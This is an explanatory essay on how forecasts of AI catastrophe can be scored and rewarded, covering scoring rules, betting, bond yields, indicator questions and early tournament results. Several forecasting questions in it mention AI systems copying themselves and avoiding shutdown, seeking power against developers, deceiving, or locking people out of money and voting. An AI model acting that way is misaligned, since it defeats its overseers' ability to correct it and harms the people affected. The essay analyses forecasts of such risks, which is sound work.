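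The Cosmos Institute essay is right about a P(doom) without a date. If the forecasts have a deadline, survival past it favours a 50% forecast over a 95% one by 10 to 1. The essay is nearly right about lower forecasts, because survival would favour 1% over 30% by just 1.4 to 1. An outcome can count against a probability without refuting it, and how heavily it counts depends on how extreme the probability was. The Cosmos Institute recommends that researchers test claims that can fail, such as the claim that a given training method produces deceptive behaviour. The results could change a P(doom), but only if the forecaster has said how.

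### Judging only the disasters that happened

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why it is misleading to judge forecasts of rare events only by the disasters that happened. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years. Italy's supreme court confirmed the scientists' acquittal in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. In both cases, people judged the forecasters on a single disaster, and hardly anyone asked how often they had predicted disasters that never came.

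If judges score a forecaster only when the disaster happens, the Brier score (lower is better) is (1 − *y*)², where *y* is the forecast probability, and the forecaster gets the best score by reporting 100%, whatever they believe. Suppose one disaster happens in 20 years. One forecaster gives a 90% chance of disaster every year and another gives 5%. In the year of the disaster, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.90, so the first forecaster looks far better. Over all 20 years, their average scores are 0.77 and 0.05, so the second did better.

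Lerch and colleagues show that the same thing happens with more realistic forecasts. They simulated 10,000 values of a quantity that usually lies between −2 and 2. One forecaster saw a partial signal of each value and used it perfectly. Another ignored the signal and always gave the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist," saw the signal but shifted every forecast upward by 2.5. In their version of the log score, lower is better.

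| Forecaster | Average log score, all cases | Average log score, highest 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the signal perfectly | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases but the best among the highest 5%. This effect is strongest when the signal is weak, so it is likely to be strong for AI. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the forecaster's incentive to predict disaster. Nobody checks the forecast unless the disaster happens, and then the forecaster gets a lot of credit.

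The filter works in the opposite direction for annihilation, since nobody would be left to praise the person who predicted it. The dilemma applies to everything short of that. If an AI system contributes to a disaster that kills thousands of people in 2029, reporters will look for whoever warned of it and will find people who gave the same warning every year. Similarly, someone will have predicted each medical breakthrough, along with a dozen others that failed.

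Judges who care most about disasters can use a proper score that gives disasters extra weight. In one version that Lerch and colleagues discuss, if no disaster happens, each forecaster's score is the log of the total probability they gave to "no disaster". If 2030 brings ordinary change, A gets ln 0.65, or −0.43, B gets ln 0.90, or −0.11, and C gets ln 0.60, or −0.51. A beats C because she gave the two disasters a total of 35% and C gave them 40%. A and C had tied on the log score for all five outcomes, and C had beaten A on the ranked probability score. A judge who picked the rule after seeing the outcome could produce any of these three results.

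Lerch and colleagues found that these weighted scores rarely identified the better forecaster more reliably than the plain log score did when both used every case. Judges who want to focus on rare events can safely select questions by the forecasts, such as every question that somebody put below 1%, as long as they score all of them, whether or not the event happened.

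## Rewarding forecasts of outcomes that would end the scoring

A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to forecast honestly only if they can collect their reward whatever the outcome. Nobody could collect it after extinction, and it might be worth little in a utopia. Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem, but each has a weakness.

### Why the best report is zero

Suppose a tournament pays people by their log score on whether humanity will be extinct by the end of 2030. A forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*. If she were paid in both cases, she would expect

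*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)

which is highest when *r* = *p*. But the first term is her score in a world where she is dead. Without it she expects

(1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)

Her belief now only multiplies the whole expression, and ln(1 − *r*) falls as *r* rises, so her best report is zero whether she believes the probability is 1% or 99%. The Brier score has the same flaw, since the expected penalty, (1 − *p*)*r*², is lowest when *r* is zero. Praise works no better than money, because it also requires people to be there to give it.

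The temptation to report zero grows with the forecaster's belief in the outcome. A forecaster who honestly reports a 90% belief expects a log score of −0.23, against 0 for reporting zero. At 10%, the expected loss from honesty is 0.09. At the XPT experts' 0.02%, it is about 0.0002, and few people would lie to avoid that. The XPT used a different method only for dates after 2030, so the problem did apply to its forecasts of extinction by 2030. It probably had little effect on the medians, but it may have lowered the answers of the most worried participants.

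On a longer list of outcomes, the forecaster does best by reporting 0% for annihilation and scaling up her other probabilities to total 100%. The woman in the earlier example, who gives 30% to annihilation, 30% to a middling world and 40% to utopia, should report 0%, 43% and 57%. The organisers would learn what she thinks will happen if people survive, but not how likely she thinks survival is.

Utopia weakens the reward more gradually. A thousand dollars means less to someone who can already have almost anything. Let *w* be the value of a unit of reward if the event happens, compared with its value if it does not. The forecaster then maximises *wp* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), and her best report is

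*r* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

| Value of the reward if the event happens | Best report if she believes 10% | If she believes 40% | If she believes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Half | 5.3% | 25% | 82% |
| One tenth | 1.1% | 6.3% | 47% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extinction always belongs on the bottom line, and utopia somewhere above it, depending on how rich people become. In the extreme case, which *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls "bliss", scarcity disappears and extra money is worth nothing. The woman in the example should then report that the middling world is certain, though she gives it only a 30% chance.

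Disasters short of extinction can go either way. Survivors may need the money badly, but the organisers may no longer exist to pay it.

### Prizes and early closing

Most forecasting contests give a prize or a title to the top scorer instead of paying by score. Suppose 50 people compete on one question, whether a disaster will kill more than 10% of humanity by the end of 2030, and their forecasts run from 1% to 3%. The person who said 1% wins if there is no disaster, and the person who said 3% wins if there is one, so someone who honestly says 2% can't win. She could say 0% instead, but if all 50 do that and draw lots for the prize, she has a 1.96% chance of winning by her own estimate. She could raise that to 2% by saying 100% while the others say 0%.

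People do play this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and his competitors' submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Scoring forecasters on more questions can reduce the gain from misreporting. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knows the true distribution behind every question and competes against 30 others on five questions. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly and 17.3% when she misreported on two questions. After about ten questions, there was much less to gain from misreporting on one of them. But in another simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, the skilled forecasters who reached the top five most often were those who moved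 their forecast nearest 50% to 0% or 100% at random. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five least often of the four types simulated.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of the prize. With two entrants, each one's chance can be one half plus half the difference between their own score and the other's, where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Each entrant's chance then behaves like a proper score, but the winner depends almost entirely on luck. If one entrant gives a disaster a 1% probability, the other gives it 10%, and it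 doesn't happen, their chances are 50.5% and 49.5%. After extinction, nobody would be left to draw the lottery.

Averaging scores over time creates a separate distortion on some platforms. According to Sempere and Lawsen, Good Judgment Open and similar sites scored a forecaster by her average Brier score over the days the question had been open. Many questions can close early in only one direction. A question about a disaster by 2030 closes on the day of the disaster, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. If the disaster happens within the first few days, the forecasts from those days make up the whole score, whereas if the question resolves "no", they are averaged with years of later forecasts.

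Sempere and Lawsen work through an event with a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and none after that, on a question that runs for a year. A forecaster minimises her expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks. In general, if the risky period is a share *s* of the whole, the best report is

*r* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

On a four-year question, a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of a catastrophe next month, and none after that, maximizes their expected score by reporting 33%. Sempere and Lawsen give a more extreme case, in which the 1% chance is concentrated in one day of a two-year question. They calculate that the best report is 99.86%, but they seem to have entered 1% as 1 rather than 0.01. The corrected figure is 88%, which is still absurdly high for someone who believes the chance is 1%.

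This distortion pushes reported probabilities up, while the missing payment after extinction pushes them down. On a question about extinction, only the downward effect remains, because a "yes" is the only result that closes the question early, and nobody would be alive to benefit. The upward effect applies to questions about disasters that leave survivors and about breakthroughs that could be announced before the deadline.

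This problem can be fixed by weighting each question by the share of its planned duration that it stayed open. Metaculus already did this in 2021, though new users were often surprised that questions closing early earned them fewer points. But no scoring formula can fix forecasters' impatience. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster who was predicting whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against a big technology company. He expected a "yes" to earn him a lot of points soon, and a "no" to come in about five years, when he would no longer care.

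### Paying people to predict one another

Paying forecasters before the deadline would remove the problem, because they would collect the same reward whether or not the world later ends. The payment would then have to depend on something other than the event. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and others proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. On a hard question, forecasters who can't talk to that group may do best by working out the right answer and assuming the group will too.

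In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor identify two assumptions behind rewarding forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. Effort must bring forecasters closer to the truth, and they must have no better way to predict the other group. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked in some settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it matched conventional scoring. But those forecasters had data on earlier outbreaks and policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction by AI.

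In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts for dates after 2030 and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Hadshar compares the fifth of each group who best predicted those answers with the whole group.

| Median forecast | All superforecasters | Best predictors among them (16 people) | All AI experts | Best predictors among them (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
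| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

People who were good at guessing what others would say were mostly less worried. Hadshar cites some evidence that people with this skill are also more accurate on short-range questions, so the table could be a weak reason to trust the lower numbers. It is weak because five experts is a very small sample and nobody knows whether the skill extends to forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. They are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other at length, so their advantage may only reflect how well they know each other.

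The method also gives a lone dissenter no reward for being right. If an engineer has good private reasons to believe the probability is 10% but expects the other group to say 0.4%, she earns the most by predicting 0.4%. She can still give 10% as her own forecast, but no payment depends on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that the method may work only once. The XPT's medians are now public, so participants in a second tournament can predict that everyone will start from 0.38% and 3% and move a little. Their answers would agree more closely without anyone having learned anything. Organisers could ask new questions, but people most want answers to the old ones. LEAP's vote-share question is related, but a vote in 2030 will settle it, so it can be scored only if there are still people to vote.

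### Markets that settle on a later forecast

An ordinary prediction market fails on extinction for the same reason a score does. A contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct is worthless because no one could collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives is a bond, since a dollar in the bank is also useful only to survivors. Its price would follow interest rates, and two traders who disagreed completely about the chance of extinction could agree on the same price.

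Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never looks at the outcome. People report their probabilities one after another. After each report the market closes with some fixed probability, and the final report stands in for the truth when all but a few of the participants are paid. If the final report is *q*, someone who reported *r* receives

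*q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*)

This is the log score with *q* in place of a yes or no. Since the formula is linear in *q*, a forecaster does best by reporting the *q* she expects on average. Suppose the last forecaster will be honest and will have seen everything she knows and more. Then the probability she expects that person to report, on average, must equal her own probability today, just as it does when she predicts her own future views. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes.

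Because the market closes at random, participants can't know that they are last. If it has a 5% chance of closing after each report, it collects 20 reports on average, and each participant thinks there is a 95% chance that someone will report after them.

The design is better than reciprocal scoring for the engineer with private evidence if she can show that evidence to later participants. The final report should then move towards her forecast, and she gets paid for having been early. If she can't show it, perhaps because it is a company secret, she is no better off than under reciprocal scoring.

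The market design's weak point is that it relies on each forecaster expecting later ones to report honestly. If everyone expects the last person to report the conventional 0.4%, then reporting 0.4% earns the most, and nothing in the market corrects that figure if it is wrong. Traders in an election market also herd, but the election result ends it. Srinivasan and colleagues note that their design also works for questions with verifiable outcomes, so organisers could test it on a few hundred ordinary questions. They would pay forecasters without using the outcomes, then compare the final reports with what happened. Even a good result would leave open whether people behave the same way when no outcome could show them wrong.

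### Bets paid in advance

Someone who bets that the world will end has to be paid in advance, because they couldn't collect afterward. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning that AI will kill everyone. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human aims has not ended the world before midnight GMT on 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if "biological humans" are still running around on the surface of the Earth. This deadline is a year earlier than the one in most forecasts "by 2030".

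Ignoring interest, the arithmetic is simple. Yudkowsky gets $100 for certain and pays $200 with probability 1 − *p*, so he breaks even when *p* is 50%. But $200 in 2030 is worth less than $200 in 2017, since money earns interest. With a yearly interest rate *i* above inflation, over *n* years, he breaks even when

*p* = 1 − (1 + *i*)ⁿ / 2

The right-hand column of the table applies the same formula to a newer bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500 adjusted for inflation if the world has not ended by the same date. The bet runs for slightly less than four years, which the table rounds up to four.

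| Interest above inflation | Break-even, 2017 bet (13 years) | Break-even, 2026 bet (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% | 48% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

So a pessimist who discounts the future at 2% a year should take the 2017 terms if she puts the probability of the end of the world above 35%. But Yudkowsky's acceptance doesn't show that his probability was that high. The economist Scott Sumner reasonably asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. Doubling the money in 13 years amounts to about 5.5% interest a year. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 4%, the bank loan would have been the better deal whatever he believed about AI.

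Caplan's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of what he believes about AI. He described the bet as mainly a prediction that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5%. If the world ends, he loses his $100 whether he bet it or put it in a savings account, so his opinion of AI hardly affects that choice. He said he would have given the same odds against the world ending for any reason.

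Yudkowsky had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and he explained half-jokingly that he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of the world surviving. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

Colbourn's terms are more informative, because doubling the money in under four years means paying at least 19% a year above inflation. Few people who could borrow more cheaply would accept that unless they thought repayment unlikely or wanted the publicity. A forecaster who saw a 10% chance of the end would have no good reason to take either bet. She would break even by repaying $111 for every $100 she received, which over 13 years is interest of only 0.8% a year, too low to distinguish her bet from an ordinary loan. Prepaid bets can therefore test almost no one except people who think the end is very likely and will come soon.

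The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to pay. A person who is sure the world will end has little reason to save for the debt, and if she does save for it, she gains nothing from the bet. One commenter on the 2017 post thought the bet's value depended most on whether both sides would remember it and bother to settle in 2030. With $100 at stake, that may be right. Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. That is fair evidence against people who put the chance of doom by 2030 at 90%, though someone who hopes to prevent the disaster may prefer not to be bankrupt if she succeeds.

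Caplan describes another bet, which covers both extremes, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six, or about 17%, assuming money is worth the same in every future.

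The probability at which Caplan's opponent breaks even depends on how much a dollar is worth to him in each outcome. If he is four times as rich in the abundant world, and a dollar is worth a quarter as much to him there, he needs a 44% chance of abundance to break even. If he is half as rich after a collapse, and a dollar is worth twice as much to him, he needs only a 9% chance of collapse. The bet can't measure expectations of extinction, because it cancels the money if either man dies before it is settled. Caplan, who is both a party and the judge, only has to find the result plausible.

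### Reading interest rates

If belief in imminent doom makes people want to borrow, economy-wide interest rates should reflect how many people hold that belief and how strongly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the same is true of belief in coming abundance. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have none. In both cases fewer people lend, more want to borrow, and the real (after-inflation) interest rate rises.

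In the standard model, a bond's yearly real yield is roughly

impatience + yearly chance of doom or bliss + *γ* × growth

Here "growth" is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With *γ* set to 1, the formula shows the effect some beliefs would have if every investor held them.

| Belief | Addition to the yearly real yield |
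|---|---|
| Growth of 30% instead of 2% | 28 percentage points |
| 20% chance of annihilation over four years | 5.7 points |
| Growth of 5% instead of 2% | 3 points |
| 10% chance of annihilation over ten years | 1.1 points |
| 0.02% chance of annihilation over eight years | 0.0025 points |

Chow and colleagues define AI that transforms the economy and goes well as AI that brings growth of 30% a year, which would have an obvious effect on bond prices. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk within a decade would add about one percentage point to bond yields, which is visible but easy to confuse with other causes. The XPT experts' estimate would move prices too little to notice among the normal changes in a minute of trading.

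Chow and colleagues checked whether growth moves interest rates, using inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to come before higher growth. Much of this evidence is correlational, and none of it involves growth near 30%.

An earlier post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in that time, or markets were badly wrong. It is hard to tell which, partly because traders have less incentive than usual to correct the market's mistakes. A trader who foresees an oil shortage that others don't expect makes money when it arrives, but one who foresees extinction profits only if others come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money.

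Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields on US government bonds moved around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which leading companies released major AI models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. They should have risen if investors had seen each release as making bliss or doom more likely. In the simple model, the fall implies that the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of bliss or doom by about 0.13 percentage points, lowered the growth they expected by that figure divided by *γ*, or did some of each. A later version of the paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, again finds that yields fell, mostly on long-term bonds.

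It seems unlikely that investors learned this much from a chatbot release. If nothing reversed the falls between releases, the 15 falls together would have lowered annual yields by two percentage points. Investors at the start of 2023 would then have had to see at least a 2% yearly chance of bliss or doom, or expect much faster growth than they did two years later. Other news may explain part of the result, since yields respond to inflation reports and central banks, and with only 15 dates, some of it could be coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi test for this by comparing release dates with other dates, which helps only if companies' release dates don't happen to line up with economic news.

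Economists also dispute whether expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates. People who can't tell whether AI will make them rich or cost them their jobs may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, people differ in their circumstances, and AI that automates most work raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. If he is right, low yields are not evidence against transformative AI. Another post on the blog, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make future money less valuable, but new goods,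 such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, could make people save more to afford them.

Chow and colleagues show that the effect of AI on share prices is ambiguous, since fast growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, and a risk of extinction lowers their value. Comparing shares with bonds may still be useful. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the ratio between the price of a risky payment and a safe one on the same date depends on expected growth but not on the chance of doom or bliss, which affects both prices equally. The ratio could therefore in principle separate faster growth from an abrupt end to scarcity or to humanity. Bonds of different lengths can also help with timing, since a danger concentrated in 2030 should raise the yield on a bond that matures in 2031 but not on one that matures in 2029.

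Prices can't show whether investors expect annihilation or a world without scarcity, because both enter the model only as a date after which owning things no longer matters. An investor who puts 30% on annihilation and 40% on a world without scarcity would pay the same for a bond as one who puts 0% on annihilation and 70% on a world without scarcity.

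## Testing forecasters on earlier events before the deadline

Prizes, bets and bond prices all work poorly for forecasts of annihilation, because annihilation removes the people who would collect. Forecasters can still be scored on indicators, which are earlier, checkable events whose results should change the probability of the dramatic outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters in this field have "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and a good indicator would provide a working proxy.

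### What makes an indicator informative

An indicator teaches a forecaster something only if her probability of the dramatic outcome would differ according to how the indicator turned out. Suppose she expects AI companies' revenue to double whether or not AI later kills everyone. Then she learns nothing about annihilation when it doubles. Bayes' rule expresses this in numbers. With D for the disaster and E for the earlier event,

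P(D, given E) = P(E, given D) × P(D) / P(E)

If E is equally likely with or without the disaster, P(E, given D) equals P(E), so the two cancel and her forecast doesn't change.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, recorded a real answer that shows the rule at work. A superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%. They gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their savings, elections, housing or free movement. If that happened, they would raise their 0.1% to 10%. Rearranging the rule gives

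P(E, given D) = 10% × 0.5% / 0.1% = 50%

So this superforecaster must think that such an event happens by 2030 in half of the futures that end in extinction but in only about 0.45% of the others, which makes it 111 times as likely in the first group. If no such event happens by 2030, the same rule gives 50% × 0.1% / 99.5%, or about 0.05%, so their estimate should halve.

The expected value of information measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from an indicator before she knows its result. McCaslin and colleagues define it as the improvement she expects in her log score on the final question. If *a* is the right probability, someone who reports *a* instead of *b* expects to gain

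G(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

The value of the indicator is the average of that gain over its two possible results:

P(E) × G(P(D, given E), P(D)) + P(not E) × G(P(D, given not E), P(D))

For the superforecaster above, this is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020. Knowing for certain whether extinction would happen would be worth 0.0079 to them, so the indicator has 25% of the maximum value, matching the study's figure. An event that is almost certain to happen, or almost certain not to, has a low value even if the unlikely outcome would greatly change the forecast.

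The rule that Hickman's sceptic broke, that P(E) × P(D, given E) can't exceed P(D), also limits how often a forecaster can expect alarming news. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, as the XPT's median superforecaster did, should expect at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever having good reason to raise it to 1%. If that forecaster says 1% in 2028, either something very unlikely has happened or the original figure was too low.

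### Questions written to be informative

McCaslin and colleagues wanted better indicators of extinction caused by AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts, 13 of whom put the probability of that outcome above 10%, and three superforecasters who put it below 10%. In interviews of about an hour, each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of the few that remained. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

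Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but chance could more easily explain it (p = .10). A separate group of 11 worried experts rated some of the same questions. The table gives each question's value as a share of the maximum.

| Question | Due | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
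|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting or travel | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI passes a Turing test set up for a well-known bet (popular question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and reliably aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

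The interview questions' ninefold advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because those due by 2030 averaged only 1.2% of the maximum and the popular ones were close to zero. The advantage also depends heavily on one person's answer. The top question's average of 3.55% includes the 25% from the superforecaster in the worked example. Without that answer, the average would drop to about 0.5% and the advantage would shrink to roughly sixfold. The comparison also favours the interview questions because the eight people who judged them had helped to pick them from the longer list. McCaslin and colleagues point out that nobody had chosen the popular questions for what they reveal about extinction. The study is decent evidence that writers can do better when they aim for informative questions, but it doesn't establish by how much.

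The two groups also wanted different evidence, with the superforecasters learning most from concrete harm and the experts from whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. The experts, who worry more, don't expect to learn much by 2030. For them, the questions due by then averaged 0.63% of the maximum informativeness, compared with 5.9% for the later ones (p = .043).

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters to consider four indicators together: the first, second and fourth in the table, and a disaster in which AI kills more than a million people and the world responds badly. If all four happened, the superforecasters' average estimate would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, still below the experts' initial 17%.

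### How much of the dispute 2030 can settle

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried and sceptical forecasters to look for indicators that would narrow their disagreement. In April and May 2023, 11 people from each side spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused their changes.

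One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would give the sceptics the real-world demonstration they wanted, while a "no" would reassure the worried group, because AI would have progressed for several more years without developing these abilities. Yet the institute estimated that one of its top questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

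A simplified example shows why the figure is so low. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% gives the METR finding a 50% chance, and would move to 30% if it came and to 10% if it didn't. A sceptic gives the finding a 10% chance and would barely move either way. If the sceptic is right about the finding's probability, the worried forecaster will end up at 12% on average, and the gap will shrink by 8 points. If her own estimate is right, she will end up at 20% on average, and the gap won't shrink. When two forecasters agree on how likely a finding is, neither can expect it to change the gap between them on average, however far the result might move them.

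The two groups gave similar forecasts for many events. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, the subjects of most public arguments, were weak indicators. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

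So even good results on the METR question would probably leave most of the dispute about 2100 unresolved at the start of 2031. The 5% is an average, though, and a surprise could resolve much more of it. The institute proposes looking for "red and green flags", unlikely events that would greatly change one side's forecast. It also admits that nobody could say how much predicting 2030 correctly should count in favour of a side's forecast for 2100.

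### The XPT's first results

Earlier events can also show who forecasts well. By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results that September and summarises them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Four of the 38 questions concerned AI progress, which nearly everyone had underestimated. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

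| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | |

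The four results aren't independent, because someone who expected slow progress in language models would have missed all four for the same reason. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, while treating them as a single piece of evidence gives about 3 to 1. The correct ratio is somewhere between the two, which supports the experts' view of how fast AI improves but is not evidence about whether fast progress would kill people.

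The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the experts again missed by more. In both fields the specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about their own technology, which helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate.

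The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the worst, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did about one standard deviation better than individuals. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

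The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also have a perfect record on human extinction until extinction happened, so its score is a poor reason to trust it on annihilation by 2030.

The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so a reader can't yet simply adopt the P(doom) of the most accurate forecasters. Skill may still be relevant, because with 38 questions, luck accounts for much of each person's score and would hide a modest correlation.

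The results weaken one argument for the sceptics. A commenter on the adversarial collaboration wrote that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records. That reasoning depends on their records being good in the relevant field, but superforecasters had given the observed AI progress less than half the probability that experts did.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

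### Yearly forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts that can be checked every year build up a track record faster. At the end of 2024, AI Digest began collecting forecasts for the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers.

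| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
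| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecaster predicted AI's performance on tests of ability well but its effects in the world poorly. Revenue was almost twice the forecast. Part of that error came from the survey's starting figure, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

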